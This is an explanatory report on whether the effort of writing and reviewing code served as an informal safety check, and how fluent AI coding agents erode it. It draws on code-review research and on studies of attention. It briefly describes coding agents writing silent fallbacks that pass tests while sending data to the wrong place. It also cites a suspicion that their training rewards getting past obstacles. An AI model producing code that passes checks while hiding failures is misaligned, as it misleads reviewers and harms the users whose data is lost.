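# Review Effort as an Informal Safety Check, and What Fluent AI Output Does to It

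## The claim that effort was a safety check

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed code change before a project adopts it. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces the practice to the formal inspections Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976. Most code review now happens on websites such as GitHub, where programmers store shared code and comment on one another's changes.

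Reviewing or otherwise using code that somebody else wrote takes time and thought, and this report calls that effort review friction. A number of programmers now argue that the friction served as a safety check that nobody had planned or written down, because people who had to work to understand a piece of code noticed errors that no test or rule was designed to catch. If they are right, AI systems that produce long, polished code in seconds are removing that check.

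### One change, from writing to merging

Suppose a small web shop's program reads its settings from a file when it starts, including the address of the database that holds customers' orders. One morning the program cannot read the file, and it crashes. To stop the crash, a programmer creates a branch, a separate line of the code where she can work without disturbing the main version. She adds a few lines that make the program use default settings if it cannot read the file, then saves the edit as a commit, a recorded step in the project's history.

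Then she opens a pull request, which submits her code changes for review. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, her colleagues now see a page with her description of the change, a space for discussion, automated test results, and the "diff", which shows line by line what she added and removed.

The tests pass because the program now starts without the file. A colleague reads the diff and asks which database the default settings point to. It is an old one, so the shop would open as usual but write the day's orders to the wrong database. He asks the programmer to make the program halt with a clear error message instead. She rewrites the lines, he approves, and she merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the project. If he had not asked about the database, the mistake would have become an escaped defect, an error that passes review and reaches use.

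The flaw in this example comes from *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, a conference talk by two engineers at Earendil (Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro, 2026). In their version, nobody asks the question, and the team discovers the flaw two hours later, when wrong records are already in the database. They chose this flaw because, in their experience, coding agents often write this kind of fallback.

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and makes code changes itself, and often opens the pull request too. Monperrus explains that a large language model runs in a loop with tools for reading and writing files, executing commands and running tests, until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition. Given the shop's crash report, an agent could deliver the branch, the commit, passing tests and a tidy description before the programmer had found the right file. Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro suspect that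 training rewards agents for code that runs and gets past the obstacle, as code that falls back on default settings does.

More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). *Agent Trends* (2026), an outside tracker, puts the share at 21% of the public pull requests it sampled up to the end of October. Its count is narrower than GitHub's because it relies largely on the marks that agents leave on public work.

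### Making, adapting and reading

People who talk about "the effort of understanding code" usually run together three activities that work quite differently.

The programmer in the shop made the change herself, so she had to find where the program loads its settings and follow what it does with them. She didn't notice the old database, but she might have, because the work took her close to it.

Adapting borrowed work means taking code, text or analysis from elsewhere and changing it until it fits. Suppose a programmer found a dozen lines for loading settings on a website. They were written for another program, the names don't match, and the first attempt fails. Each failure makes her go back and study the code, but only enough to get it running, so she may still not understand parts of it.

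The colleague is supposed to read the change carefully before approving it, but nothing enforces this. He can click "approve" after ten seconds, and the record will look the same as if he had spent an hour. Scrutiny (how closely a reviewer examines a change) therefore has to be distinguished from approval.

A coding agent writes most of the code and also does most of the adapting, since it edits its own output until the tests pass. People are left mainly with reading, and they have more to read. Reviewers or machines must now catch any errors that programmers used to catch while writing and adapting code. Evidence about one of these activities also does not carry over to another. If reviewers find few bugs, that suggests reading is a weak check, but it does not show how many errors programmers caught while they wrote.

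### The argument as its holders make it

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis describes how writing code checks a programmer's understanding. A programmer with a non-trivial task in unfamiliar code must comprehend the code first, or she will most likely get nowhere. Spinellis calls this an objective "built-in control gate" in human-only development, because people who do not understand the code cannot contribute to it. By contrast, an AI agent's change has already passed the automated tests when it reaches a person, who must then judge whether they understand it, with no external check on that judgment.

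Spinellis then gives reasons to expect the judgment to be poor. People with little competence tend to overrate it, which is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, and he concludes that junior programmers are at greater risk. People also believe they understand how things work in far more depth than they do. A language model builds its output from likely continuations, so even its faulty code tends to look right. Surface plausibility here means looking correct and professional, whether or not the work is correct. He also cites automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

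This argument has a gap, because reviewers of human code never had to pass the check either. In 2015, a colleague could approve a change without understanding it. If Spinellis is right, the older process ensured that one person, the author, understood the change. When an agent is the author, there may be nobody who does. The check was also coarse. The shop's programmer understood enough to make the program start, but the check didn't catch her error.

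In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues that code review worked because of a "happy accident of relative speed". Experienced engineers could read a change faster than their junior colleagues could write one. Review therefore kept pace without anyone planning for it, and the team learned how its system fitted together as a by-product of reading each other's diffs. An agent reverses this ratio because it can write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. Osmani's earlier essay, *Comprehension Debt* (2026), is named after the resulting gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands. He thinks this gap is more dangerous than ordinary untidy code because people notice slow builds and tangled modules, while code that nobody understands can look clean and pass every test.

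Osmani says he is more optimistic about agents than ever, and he uses them to sort pull requests for his own projects. If reading was faster than writing, as he says, then reviewers could keep up, but that doesn't show that they read carefully. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, makes the same historical comparison in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), but adds that reviewing often felt slower than writing because pull requests sat in queues until someone picked them up.

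In their talk, Ronacher and Cristina Poncela Cubeiro argue that some obstacles make a person stop and decide something, and that without the obstacle the decision may never happen. "Without friction, there is no steering," they say. They give several reasons why people stop less. The next prompt might finish the feature, so it is hard not to type it. A stream of output feels like progress. A programmer feels uneasy about writing a bad fallback, but an agent supplies no equivalent of that unease. And the size of a 5,000-line pull request makes people disengage just when they most need to think.

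They also point out that marketing staff, former engineers turned chief executives, and agents now submit code, while the engineering team still answers for the result. The people and agents writing code come to outnumber the people who can be held accountable, and the team starts to skip reviews or approve changes with little scrutiny. They grant that much of the friction in software work is merely annoying and should go, but they want to keep the stops at consequential points, such as a database migration, a change to who may access what, or a new dependency on outside code. According to the written version of the talk, their review tool sends mechanical bugs back to the agent and lists these decisions separately for a person, although it does not block the merge if the person ignores them.

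Maintainers of open-source projects, which accept changes from strangers, make a related claim about who contributes. In the days of mailing lists, a newcomer had to learn a project's customs, format a change correctly and explain why it mattered. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) calls this friction a "natural, if imperfect filter". It selected for people who had engaged with the project, though it did not guarantee quality and also shut out people who might have been useful. Mitchell Hashimoto makes a similar point in his description of Vouch, his tool for admitting only contributors whom trusted people vouch for. He writes, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*, that the effort of understanding a codebase and changing it had been enough of a filter for his projects for over 20 years.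 Abigail Cabunoc Mayes writes on GitHub's blog that clean code used to be a sign that someone had spent time understanding the project, but that it is a much weaker sign when AI can generate it in seconds.

The general idea predates the dispute over code review and applies beyond software. The essayist Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that friction is bad by default but "can be load bearing", meaning that something depends on it even though nobody put it there for that purpose. One of his examples is job applications, which once took enough effort that employers received few enough to read them all.

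These arguments reach the same conclusion through different mechanisms, so a fix for one may not fix another. If agents wrote only as much code as people used to, Osmani's worry would mostly go away, but Spinellis's would remain, because a reviewer can wrongly believe he understands even a single agent-written change. Admitting only known contributors would restore the open-source filter but wouldn't help a company whose own trusted staff submit agents' work.

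The rival view is that human review never caught many serious errors. Monperrus states this view most fully and adds that better checks exist, chiefly independent agents that review every change, with people reviewing only the risky ones. *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026) comes close to this view when it suggests that teams have used review to solve the wrong problems.

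### Four claims that evidence can test

Both camps argue mostly from experience. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, says of the two futures that people usually imagine for review, one with humans firmly in place and one with agents merging everything, that they "remain rooted in folk wisdom". The same could be said of the past that Spinellis and Osmani describe. To test it, one has to break the story into pieces:

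1. The effort of making, adapting or reading code caught errors that formal checks missed.
2. Fluent AI output reduces people's scrutiny, or reduces what the same scrutiny finds.
3. More harm gets through as a result.
4. Something else can do the job that the effort did.

The parts of this claim can be true or false independently. Harm may rise because there is so much more code, even if effort caught very little. People may also review less closely without any increase in harm, if agents make few enough mistakes. And if a substitute works well, a team can accept that effort was a real check and still give it up without regret. Showing that effort once caught errors is therefore not enough to defend human review. Anyone who wants to abolish it has to show that a substitute works, which doesn't follow from human reviewers being poor.

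The claim about fluent output covers two different failures, careless reading and fruitless reading. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe both most clearly in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They sampled 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, used language models to label what practitioners said, and assembled the opinions by hand into a causal theory. In their theory, people read less deeply when they have many reviews to do or when polished code makes them less wary. The theory also explains why attentive reading can fail. No human formed the intention behind an agent's code, so reviewers have nobody to ask what it was meant to do and therefore lack a standard for judging it.

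The theory also includes an opposing effect, in which some programmers distrust AI code and read it more carefully than they would a colleague's. This should catch more problems and take longer, so the direction of the overall effect remains an open question. Agarwal and colleagues state that they have mapped what practitioners believe and have not yet tested their propositions. They excluded academic studies from the material they coded to avoid mixing belief with measurement.

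### Counting what escapes

A small formula keeps the claims in order. Let N be the number of changes, p the share of them that are defective, and d the share of the defective ones that review catches. Then

escaped defects = N × p × (1 − d)

Different kinds of effort affect different terms. Reading code in order to approve it affects d. Writing or adapting code has an earlier effect. It lowers p because programmers who understand the code submit fewer mistakes, and it lowers N because some people give up and submit nothing. Spinellis's gate and Hashimoto's filter therefore mostly concern N and p, even though the debate is nominally about review.

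In an example with invented numbers, a team makes 100 changes before adopting AI, 5% are defective, and review catches 60% of those. With AI, the team makes 300 changes and the defect rate falls to 3%, but reviewers catch only 30% of the defective changes.

| | Changes (N) | Defective (p) | Defective changes | Caught (d) | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 5% | 5 | 60% | 2 |
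| With AI | 300 | 3% | 9 | 30% | 6.3 |
| With AI, review as good as before | 300 | 3% | 9 | 60% | 3.6 |
| With AI, escapes back to 2 | 300 | 3% | 9 | about 78% | 2 |

The number of defects that escape review rises from 2 to 6.3, even though each change is less likely to be defective than before. Weaker review explains much of the increase, but not all of it. If reviewers had kept catching 60% of defects, 3.6 would still have escaped, because the number of changes grew faster than the defect rate fell. To bring escapes back to 2, reviewers would have to catch about 78% of defects, more than they caught when they had a third as much to read. Alternatively, if they still caught only 30%, the share of defective changes would have to fall from 3% to a little under 1%.

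The rate of escaped defects per change barely rises, from 2 in 100 (2%) before AI to 6.3 in 300 (2.1%) with AI. A researcher who measured only that rate would find almost no difference, while the people who deal with failures would have about three times as many. Which figure matters depends on what the extra changes are worth. Tripling the defects may be acceptable if the 300 changes give customers three times as much useful software, but not if most of the changes are padding.

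The same fall in d can also happen in two ways. Reviewers might properly examine only half the changes and catch 60% of the defects in those, or they might examine every change and catch 30%. The same number of defects get through in both cases, but the first team needs more time or fewer pull requests, while extra time may not help the second much.

The formula ignores how serious a mistake is, so a misplaced button counts as much as a day of lost orders. It also treats all changes as equal in size. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta the lines of code per change more than doubled in a year, while changes per developer rose by half. A longer change has more room for mistakes and is harder to read, so growth in size can raise p and lower d. The two are also linked in another way. If reviewers relax because they seldom find anything wrong, better code from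 the agents will lower d, and the weaker review will offset some of the gain in quality.

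## What review and copying caught before AI

Whether AI output has weakened review depends partly on how good review was before, which the formula represents as d, the share of defective changes that reviewers caught. Companies can't look up d because nobody has a list of all the defects that reviewers could have found. Review records show the problems reviewers raised, and bug trackers show some of the defects users ran into later. Researchers have therefore had to study the question indirectly, and most of the studies here date from 2013 to 2020, when people still wrote nearly all code.

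### What reviewers found

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) examined code review at Microsoft. The researchers watched 17 developers review code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing for 44% of both the managers and the programmers, but only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects. Twice as many dealt with improvements such as removing unused code or making code easier to read.

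Most of the defect comments pointed out simple slips in logic, such as an overlooked corner case or a wrong configuration value. The shop's fallback to an old database is roughly this kind of mistake, so an ordinary reviewer would plausibly have caught it. Only six comments concerned high-level problems, and only five concerned security.

Bacchelli and Bird attribute this to how well reviewers understand the code. The programmers they surveyed said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other goal of review. About 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed. When reviewers did not understand a change, they read the description, tried to run the code or emailed the author, and in 20% to 40% of cases they talked to someone in person. This supports part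 of the argument for review friction, since the reviewers who understood the code were the ones who found subtle errors. But several interviewees complained of colleagues who looked only for easy mistakes, which casts doubt on the idea that reviewers routinely made the effort.

The 14% figure doesn't measure the share of defects that review catches, and one comment about lost orders can matter more than fifty about variable names. Comments also don't show exactly what review fixes, because programmers ignore some of them. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) therefore compared the code that programmers submitted with the code that reviewers finally accepted, and classified more than 1,400 differences by hand. The code came from two open-source programs, ConQAT, which monitors software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. About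 75% of the changes made the code easier to maintain without altering what it did, and the other 25% altered its behaviour.

Among ConQAT's most recently closed tasks, review led to an average of four changes per task. If a quarter of those affected behaviour, that is roughly one per task. The changes were spread unevenly, with more than half of the tasks passing review unchanged while one had 110 changes. Not every change in behaviour repairs a defect.

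The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues that its main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand, and that catching bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit (*Modern Code Review*, 2018). The researchers also asked engineers about a change that a colleague had recently reviewed. Only 2 of the 44 who answered said the comments had found a bug, although all 44 considered code review at Google valuable.

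Taken at face value, 2 in 44 is an estimate of p × d, the share of all changes in which a reviewer catches a defect, but we can't work out p and d separately from it. Reviewers caught nearly all of the defects if 5% of the changes were defective, but only about one in eleven if half were. This is why people can look at the same low number of bug reports and conclude either that review is useless or that the code was good. Even the estimate of the product is uncertain, because the sample is tiny and made up of volunteers.

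### Approvals without comment

In a study of five large projects, presented in 2024 at the software maintenance conference ICSME, reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without a single comment, which may mean they were not reading the code. This is the most quoted figure on the subject, and it reached a wider audience through essays such as Voss's *The Merge Is the Signature*. According to Voss, the study also found that pull request authors more often pushed further commits after a comment-free approval, so the projects merged some code that the reviewer had not approved.

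The older records show the same pattern, so the exact percentage matters little. Sadowski and colleagues analysed the logs of about 9 million changes at Google. Most of the changes had one reviewer and no comments beyond the permission to commit. More than half of the recent ConQAT tasks, and more than half of the sampled GROMACS tasks, passed review unchanged.

Silence is weak evidence of inattention, though. A reviewer who reads 20 lines closely and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write. Some discussion also took place in person, as it did at Microsoft, and was not recorded in the review tool. At Google, where the typical change was only 24 lines long, the median developer reviewed 4 changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week on review, or about 40 minutes per change. This estimate is crude because the two medians come from different periods and may not describe the same person, but it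 is hard to reconcile with most reviewers approving changes after ten seconds.

Outside companies with strict rules, many changes got no review at all. Beller and colleagues started with more than 30 established open-source projects that claimed to review code, and found only two that reviewed every change as claimed. Many well-known projects mostly reviewed newcomers' work. A maintainer of Tycho, a build tool, explained that committers only had to give others a chance to review a change, typically by posting it and waiting three days. The earlier practice that people now compare with AI-era review was therefore uneven, ranging from teams that read each other's code carefully to teams whose review tool had an empty database.

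### Did reviewed code break less often?

Another way to estimate the value of review is to check whether code that was reviewed more had fewer bugs later. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) did this in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* for four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component (a folder of files), they counted the bugs that developers fixed in the six months after release. They then used a regression, a statistical model, to estimate how review related to the number of bugs, holding constant other factors such as the component's size and its earlier bugs.

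Their models associated low review coverage with up to two extra defects per component, and low participation, such as approval without discussion, with up to five. Coverage added significant explanatory power in only two of the four releases. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the work, also found a link between defects and reviewers' expertise.

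Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, studied single commits rather than whole components. They took bugs that developers had fixed and traced the faulty lines to the commits that last changed them. In LibreOffice, an office suite, they traced bugs to about 6% of unreviewed commits and 3% of reviewed ones. In Scilab, a program for numerical computing, the figures were 13% and 5%. They also found a gap in part of Android, but its size is unclear because their text gives 17% and 5%, while the counts in their table give 26% for unreviewed commits. Large commits are more likely to contain a faulty line, but reviewed commits were larger in LibreOffice and Scilab, so size cannot explain the gap in those two projects.

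If reviewed and unreviewed commits in LibreOffice were equally faulty before review, then review removed about half of the defects, and d was around 50%. This estimate depends on that assumption, which may be wrong because people chose which commits to send for review. Beller and colleagues found that LibreOffice mostly reviewed code by new developers. Newcomers may make more mistakes, in which case review removed more than half of the defects, or they may get easier and safer tasks, in which case it removed less. Bavota and Russo also counted a commit as unreviewed if they could not link it to a reviewer in Gerrit, the projects' review tool, so they would have misclassified a commit that people had discussed by email. McIntosh and colleagues had dropped both projects from their own study because they could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of LibreOffice's to a review.

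The strongest challenge came from a replication, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020). It repeated the analysis on the Qt data, which McIntosh supplied, and then applied the same methods to Google's Chrome browser. The effects of the review measures changed from one release to the next and depended on which of several overlapping variables the researchers kept in the model. For Qt 5.0, the model explained 62% of the variation in defects with the review measures and 61% without them. Earlier defects, the amount of code and the pattern of authorship accounted for most of what the model explained. Krutauz and colleagues discussed this with McIntosh, who thought it unlikely that review measures would explain more than the traditional ones.

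They then used a Bayesian network, a model of which variables depend directly on which others, and found no direct connection between any review measure and later defects. For example, changes without discussion tended to occur in files with a history of bugs, and those files went on to have more bugs. The file's history may explain both the lack of discussion and the later defects, but a researcher who looked only at those two would conclude that the lack of discussion lets bugs through.

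The replication undermines the specific claim that more comments, more reviewers or longer reviews mean fewer escaped defects. Bavota and Russo had already found no reliable difference in the number of comments between reviewed commits that led to bugs and those that did not. The replication does not show that review does nothing, however. Chrome requires a review of every change, and in Qt 5.0 reviewers had covered 10,003 of 10,163 commits. Neither project has much unreviewed code for comparison, so the replication mostly compares more active reviews with less active ones. Its measures are also a poor guide to how carefully reviewers read the code. For instance, review time runs from upload to approval, so a change that waits two days and then gets ten seconds of reading looks like a slow, careful review.

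### Problems that nobody was looking for

Most studies of review cannot show whether it caught errors that no rule was designed to catch, because they count either all problems or only bugs. *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2019) comes closer by studying code smells, which are signs of poor design, such as a class (a self-contained unit of code) that has grown too large or does too many unrelated jobs. The researchers measured the smells in each file before and after review, using 21,879 reviews from seven projects. Comparing a file with its own earlier version avoids many of the problems of comparing different files.

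Reviews with more activity and more participants were more likely to make a code smell less severe. The researchers then examined 365 improvements by hand. In 95% of them, the reviewer had asked for something else, and the design got better as a side effect.

Beller and colleagues similarly found that between 10% and 22% of the changes authors made during review did not answer any comment. ConQAT's developers explained that authors had nearly always made these changes on their own initiative, but authors did this only in tasks where a reviewer had commented on something. Plausibly, a comment sends the author back to the code, where she notices other things. If so, part of the benefit of review comes from the author's effort rather than the reviewer's, and that part is lost when a reviewer approves a change without commenting.

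This is the best evidence in the older record for an unplanned check, but it supports only a modest one. Pascarella and colleagues studied poor design, not bugs, and they hand-checked only cases where a code smell had diminished, so their sample cannot show how often review made things worse.

### Change size and reading speed

Programmers have long shared the rule that nobody should review more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. It goes back to Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which describes 2,500 reviews, covering 3.2 million lines, by a team of 50 developers at Cisco over ten months. Cohen found that reviewers logged fewer defects per thousand lines as changes grew longer, and also when they read faster than a few hundred lines an hour. His company, Smart Bear, sold the review tool that the team used.

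The pattern fits the common experience of giving up halfway through a long diff, but the measure exaggerates it. A reviewer who reports two defects in every change, whatever its length, scores 20 per thousand lines on a 100-line change and 2 per thousand on a 1,000-line change. She may have stopped reading the longer change, or it may have contained mostly routine code with few defects. At Google, changes of more than about 1,250 lines attracted fewer comments than somewhat shorter ones, and Sadowski and colleagues point out that such changes often consist of machine-generated code or large deletions. Neither the Cisco team nor anyone else had a count of the defects that reviewers missed.

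Experimenters can get around this by planting the defects themselves. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), Di Biase and colleagues recruited 28 professional developers and graduate students to review changes to a small arcade game. The participants first added three features to the game to learn the code. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes that added a new behaviour for one of the enemies, reorganised existing code, and contained three planted bugs. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received the new behaviour and the reorganisation in separate pull requests.

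| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found (of 42) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Reviewers of the split change raised fewer false alarms, and this was the only statistically significant difference. They did not find significantly more bugs, but with 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It was also a weak test of Cohen's rule, since the 100-line change was well below his limit even without splitting. Di Biase and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which reviewers did significantly better on small changes than on long, complex ones.

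Across both groups, participants found 37 of a possible 84 bugs, or 44%, and only one person found the third bug. The conditions were favourable in most respects: the change was short, the participants had just worked on the same program, they knew to look for functional errors, and software recorded their screens. But they worked at roughly 420 lines an hour, and Krutauz and colleagues class a review as rushed above 200. An experiment with three bugs in one small game cannot establish d for working programmers, and people who have known the code for years might do better. Still, the result suggests that review catches a substantial share of bugs, but that understanding a change does not reliably reveal what is wrong with it.

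### Code copied from websites

Programmers were using code they had not written and did not fully understand long before coding agents existed. Many took it from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, often with a few lines of code. This is the closest precedent for borrowing work from an AI, and it lets us test whether the effort of adapting code catches mistakes.

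A programmer's phone app, for example, cannot connect to its server because the phone does not recognise the server's security certificate. She searches for the error message and finds an answer that switches off the certificate check. She pastes it in, renames a few things until it compiles, and the app connects. Now anyone on the same network can pose as the server and read what users send. Adapting the code took some effort, but she was only trying to remove the error, and the security hole didn't produce one.

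In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Acar, Backes and colleagues tested how much the source of code matters. They asked 54 Android developers to solve security-relevant programming tasks under time pressure. Some could use only Stack Overflow, some only the official documentation, some only books, and the rest whatever they liked. The Stack Overflow group wrote significantly less secure code than the documentation and book groups, but got more of their code working than the documentation group.

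The experiment can't establish that the slower route forced people to think, because the sources differed in quality as well as in the effort they required. The researchers checked the 139 Stack Overflow discussions that participants had opened and found secure code in only 17% of them. A programmer who copied carelessly from a good source might have done as well as the people who struggled through the documentation. The result does show that having to make the code work did not compensate for a bad source.

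For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to separate secure from insecure snippets on the site, then searched 1.3 million published Android apps for matching code. They found security-related snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those, nearly 200,000 apps, contained at least one insecure snippet.

So adaptation did not reliably keep insecure code out. The study cannot show how often it did, because programmers who fixed the flaw, or who abandoned the snippet and wrote their own code, left no insecure match to find. A match also does not prove that the app's developer copied from the website, since the code in both may have come from somewhere else.

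Even so, the two studies together suggest that adapting borrowed code catches errors that stop the program from working, because the programmer cannot finish until she has dealt with them. They also suggest that it does little against errors that leave the program running. That weakens the claim that people who had to work to adapt borrowed code used to notice errors that tests missed. In the certificate example, the programmer's effort, much like a test, checks little beyond whether the program works.

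### Houck and Laycock on what review is for

Brian Houck and Rachel Laycock disagreed on a conference panel and continued the argument in print in the summer of 2026. Houck works at DX, which measures developer productivity, and Laycock is chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks. Neither bases the case for review on catching bugs.

Houck's best argument is that a team might lose some of the benefits of review without noticing. He writes that full automation would seem inevitable if review existed only to find defects, but teams also used it to share knowledge, teach junior engineers how experienced ones think, and make people feel responsible for code they had not written. He acknowledges that they did not do this well. In a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers that he cites, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they sent for review,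 and reviewers often argued about trivia while serious problems went unexamined. He wants teams to fix these habits and let AI take over the routine checks, so that people can focus on judgment.

Laycock accepts his list of benefits but asks why anyone would wait for a pull request to get them, since by then somebody has already chosen a design and built it. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, she argues that two people who program together learn more from each other than a reviewer learns from the finished solution, and that a team that wants a sound architecture should design it together before anyone writes code. She writes that engineers need to "understand systems, not diffs". She would automate whatever a machine can check and keep human review for exceptions, such as a fundamental change of architecture, a sensitive security boundary, or a change the team does not feel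 confident about.

The older studies give some support to Houck's claim about knowledge. Sadowski and colleagues found that Google's developers had seen clearly more files than they had edited, because they reviewed other people's code. Developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, as one would expect if review teaches newcomers. But developers can open a file without understanding it, and none of these studies tested what reviewers remembered.

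The evidence on design supports Laycock. Only six of the 570 comments at Microsoft raised a high-level defect, and reviewers who wanted to understand a change often left the review tool and talked to someone. Reviewers gave their best feedback on code they already knew, so they brought at least as much understanding to the review as they gained from it. That is a reason to build understanding earlier, as she proposes. But none of these studies compared review with pairing or joint design, so they cannot show that her alternative would spread knowledge better.

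Laycock's proposal is weaker on small mistakes in finished code. A design session would probably not have settled what the shop's program should do when its settings file is missing, because nobody would have thought to ask. Pair programming might have caught the mistake, since a colleague would have watched the programmer type the fallback. But if an agent writes those lines, the pair can catch the mistake only by reading them afterward, which is the task she hoped to make rare.

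## Research on fluency, fatigue and falling attention

Review records show what reviewers wrote and when they approved a change, but not how closely they were paying attention. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied attention by controlling what people look at and counting what they miss. Most of their tasks are much simpler than code review. A volunteer might watch a dial, search a picture for a tool, or judge whether a city is in a certain country. These experiments can show that attention fails in a particular way, but usually not how often this happens when a programmer reviews a long diff.

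### Polish and belief

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes something in. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some were in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the easily read statements to be true more often. Colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true, so ease of reading alone seems to have made the difference.

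This is weak support for the worry that polished AI output gets undeserved trust. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, and it may not be real. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. The evidence that repetition increases belief is stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which covered 182 studies, found that people rate repeated claims as truer, by about 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for publication bias. Agents write code full of familiar patterns, so repetition may be the closer parallel, although the volunteers in such studies, unlike code reviewers, weren't usually looking for faults.

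Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argues that people rely on fluency because they have learned that fluent statements tend to be true. When he reversed that relationship in a learning phase, participants became less likely to judge fluent statements true than disfluent ones. This suggests that reviewers could learn to stop trusting polish. Researchers call this trust calibration, which means matching reliance on a source to its past reliability. But calibration needs feedback, and a reviewer may not hear about a missed bug for months, if at all.

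A few studies have used code. Alarcon and colleagues (2017) asked professional programmers how far they would trust code they had not written, and varied its readability, organisation and stated source. The programmers rated readable code as more trustworthy. *The Influence of Personality on Code Reuse* (Ryan, Walter and colleagues, 2019) reports that all of that code compiled and was free of vulnerabilities, so the ratings depended on differences that did not affect its safety. The ratings do not show that a programmer would miss a bug in tidy code.

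Tidiness also helps reviewers. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment by Albayrak and Davenport, who spoiled the naming and indentation of some code and asked people to find its defects. The participants found fewer real defects and reported more false ones. Polish may therefore make reviewers less suspicious but also make code easier to check, and no theory of fluency predicts which effect will be larger.

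### Whether difficulty makes people think

A stronger version of the argument for friction is that difficulty itself prompts careful thought. In the best-known evidence for this, a 2007 experiment, Alter and colleagues gave 40 people three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Participants who read the problems in a faint, hard-to-read font got more of them right.

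*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, and the benefit disappeared. The average score was 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). Hard fonts slowed participants down slightly, but Meyer and colleagues found little evidence that people reasoned more carefully.

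This finding means that slowness is a poor sign of thought, and that making a diff unpleasant to read probably won't make anyone review it better. It doesn't refute Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro, because they want programmers to stop and make a decision, which a faint font does not require.

Stronger research supports Spinellis's claim that people overrate their understanding. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how a device worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for devices with more visible parts, apparently because people mistook seeing the parts for knowing how they worked together.

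A diff shows every changed line, so the colleague in the web shop could have followed each line of the fallback and felt that he understood it without ever asking which database it would open. This is an extrapolation, since Rozenblit and Keil tested people's memory of familiar objects rather than code in front of them. But their procedure also suggests asking reviewers to explain a change as a check, because participants discovered the gap in their understanding only when they had to produce an explanation, and reviewers can click "approve" without giving one.

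### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, radar operators on long shifts missed clearly visible signals. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. In results published in 1948, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

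Unlike Mackworth's subjects, who sat waiting for a pointer to jump, code reviewers choose where to look, can take breaks, and often find the material interesting. His result is most relevant to someone who spends an afternoon approving a series of similar agent-written changes.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have not been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, a task they designed to resemble baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely found a tool gave up sooner, though the tools were no harder to see.

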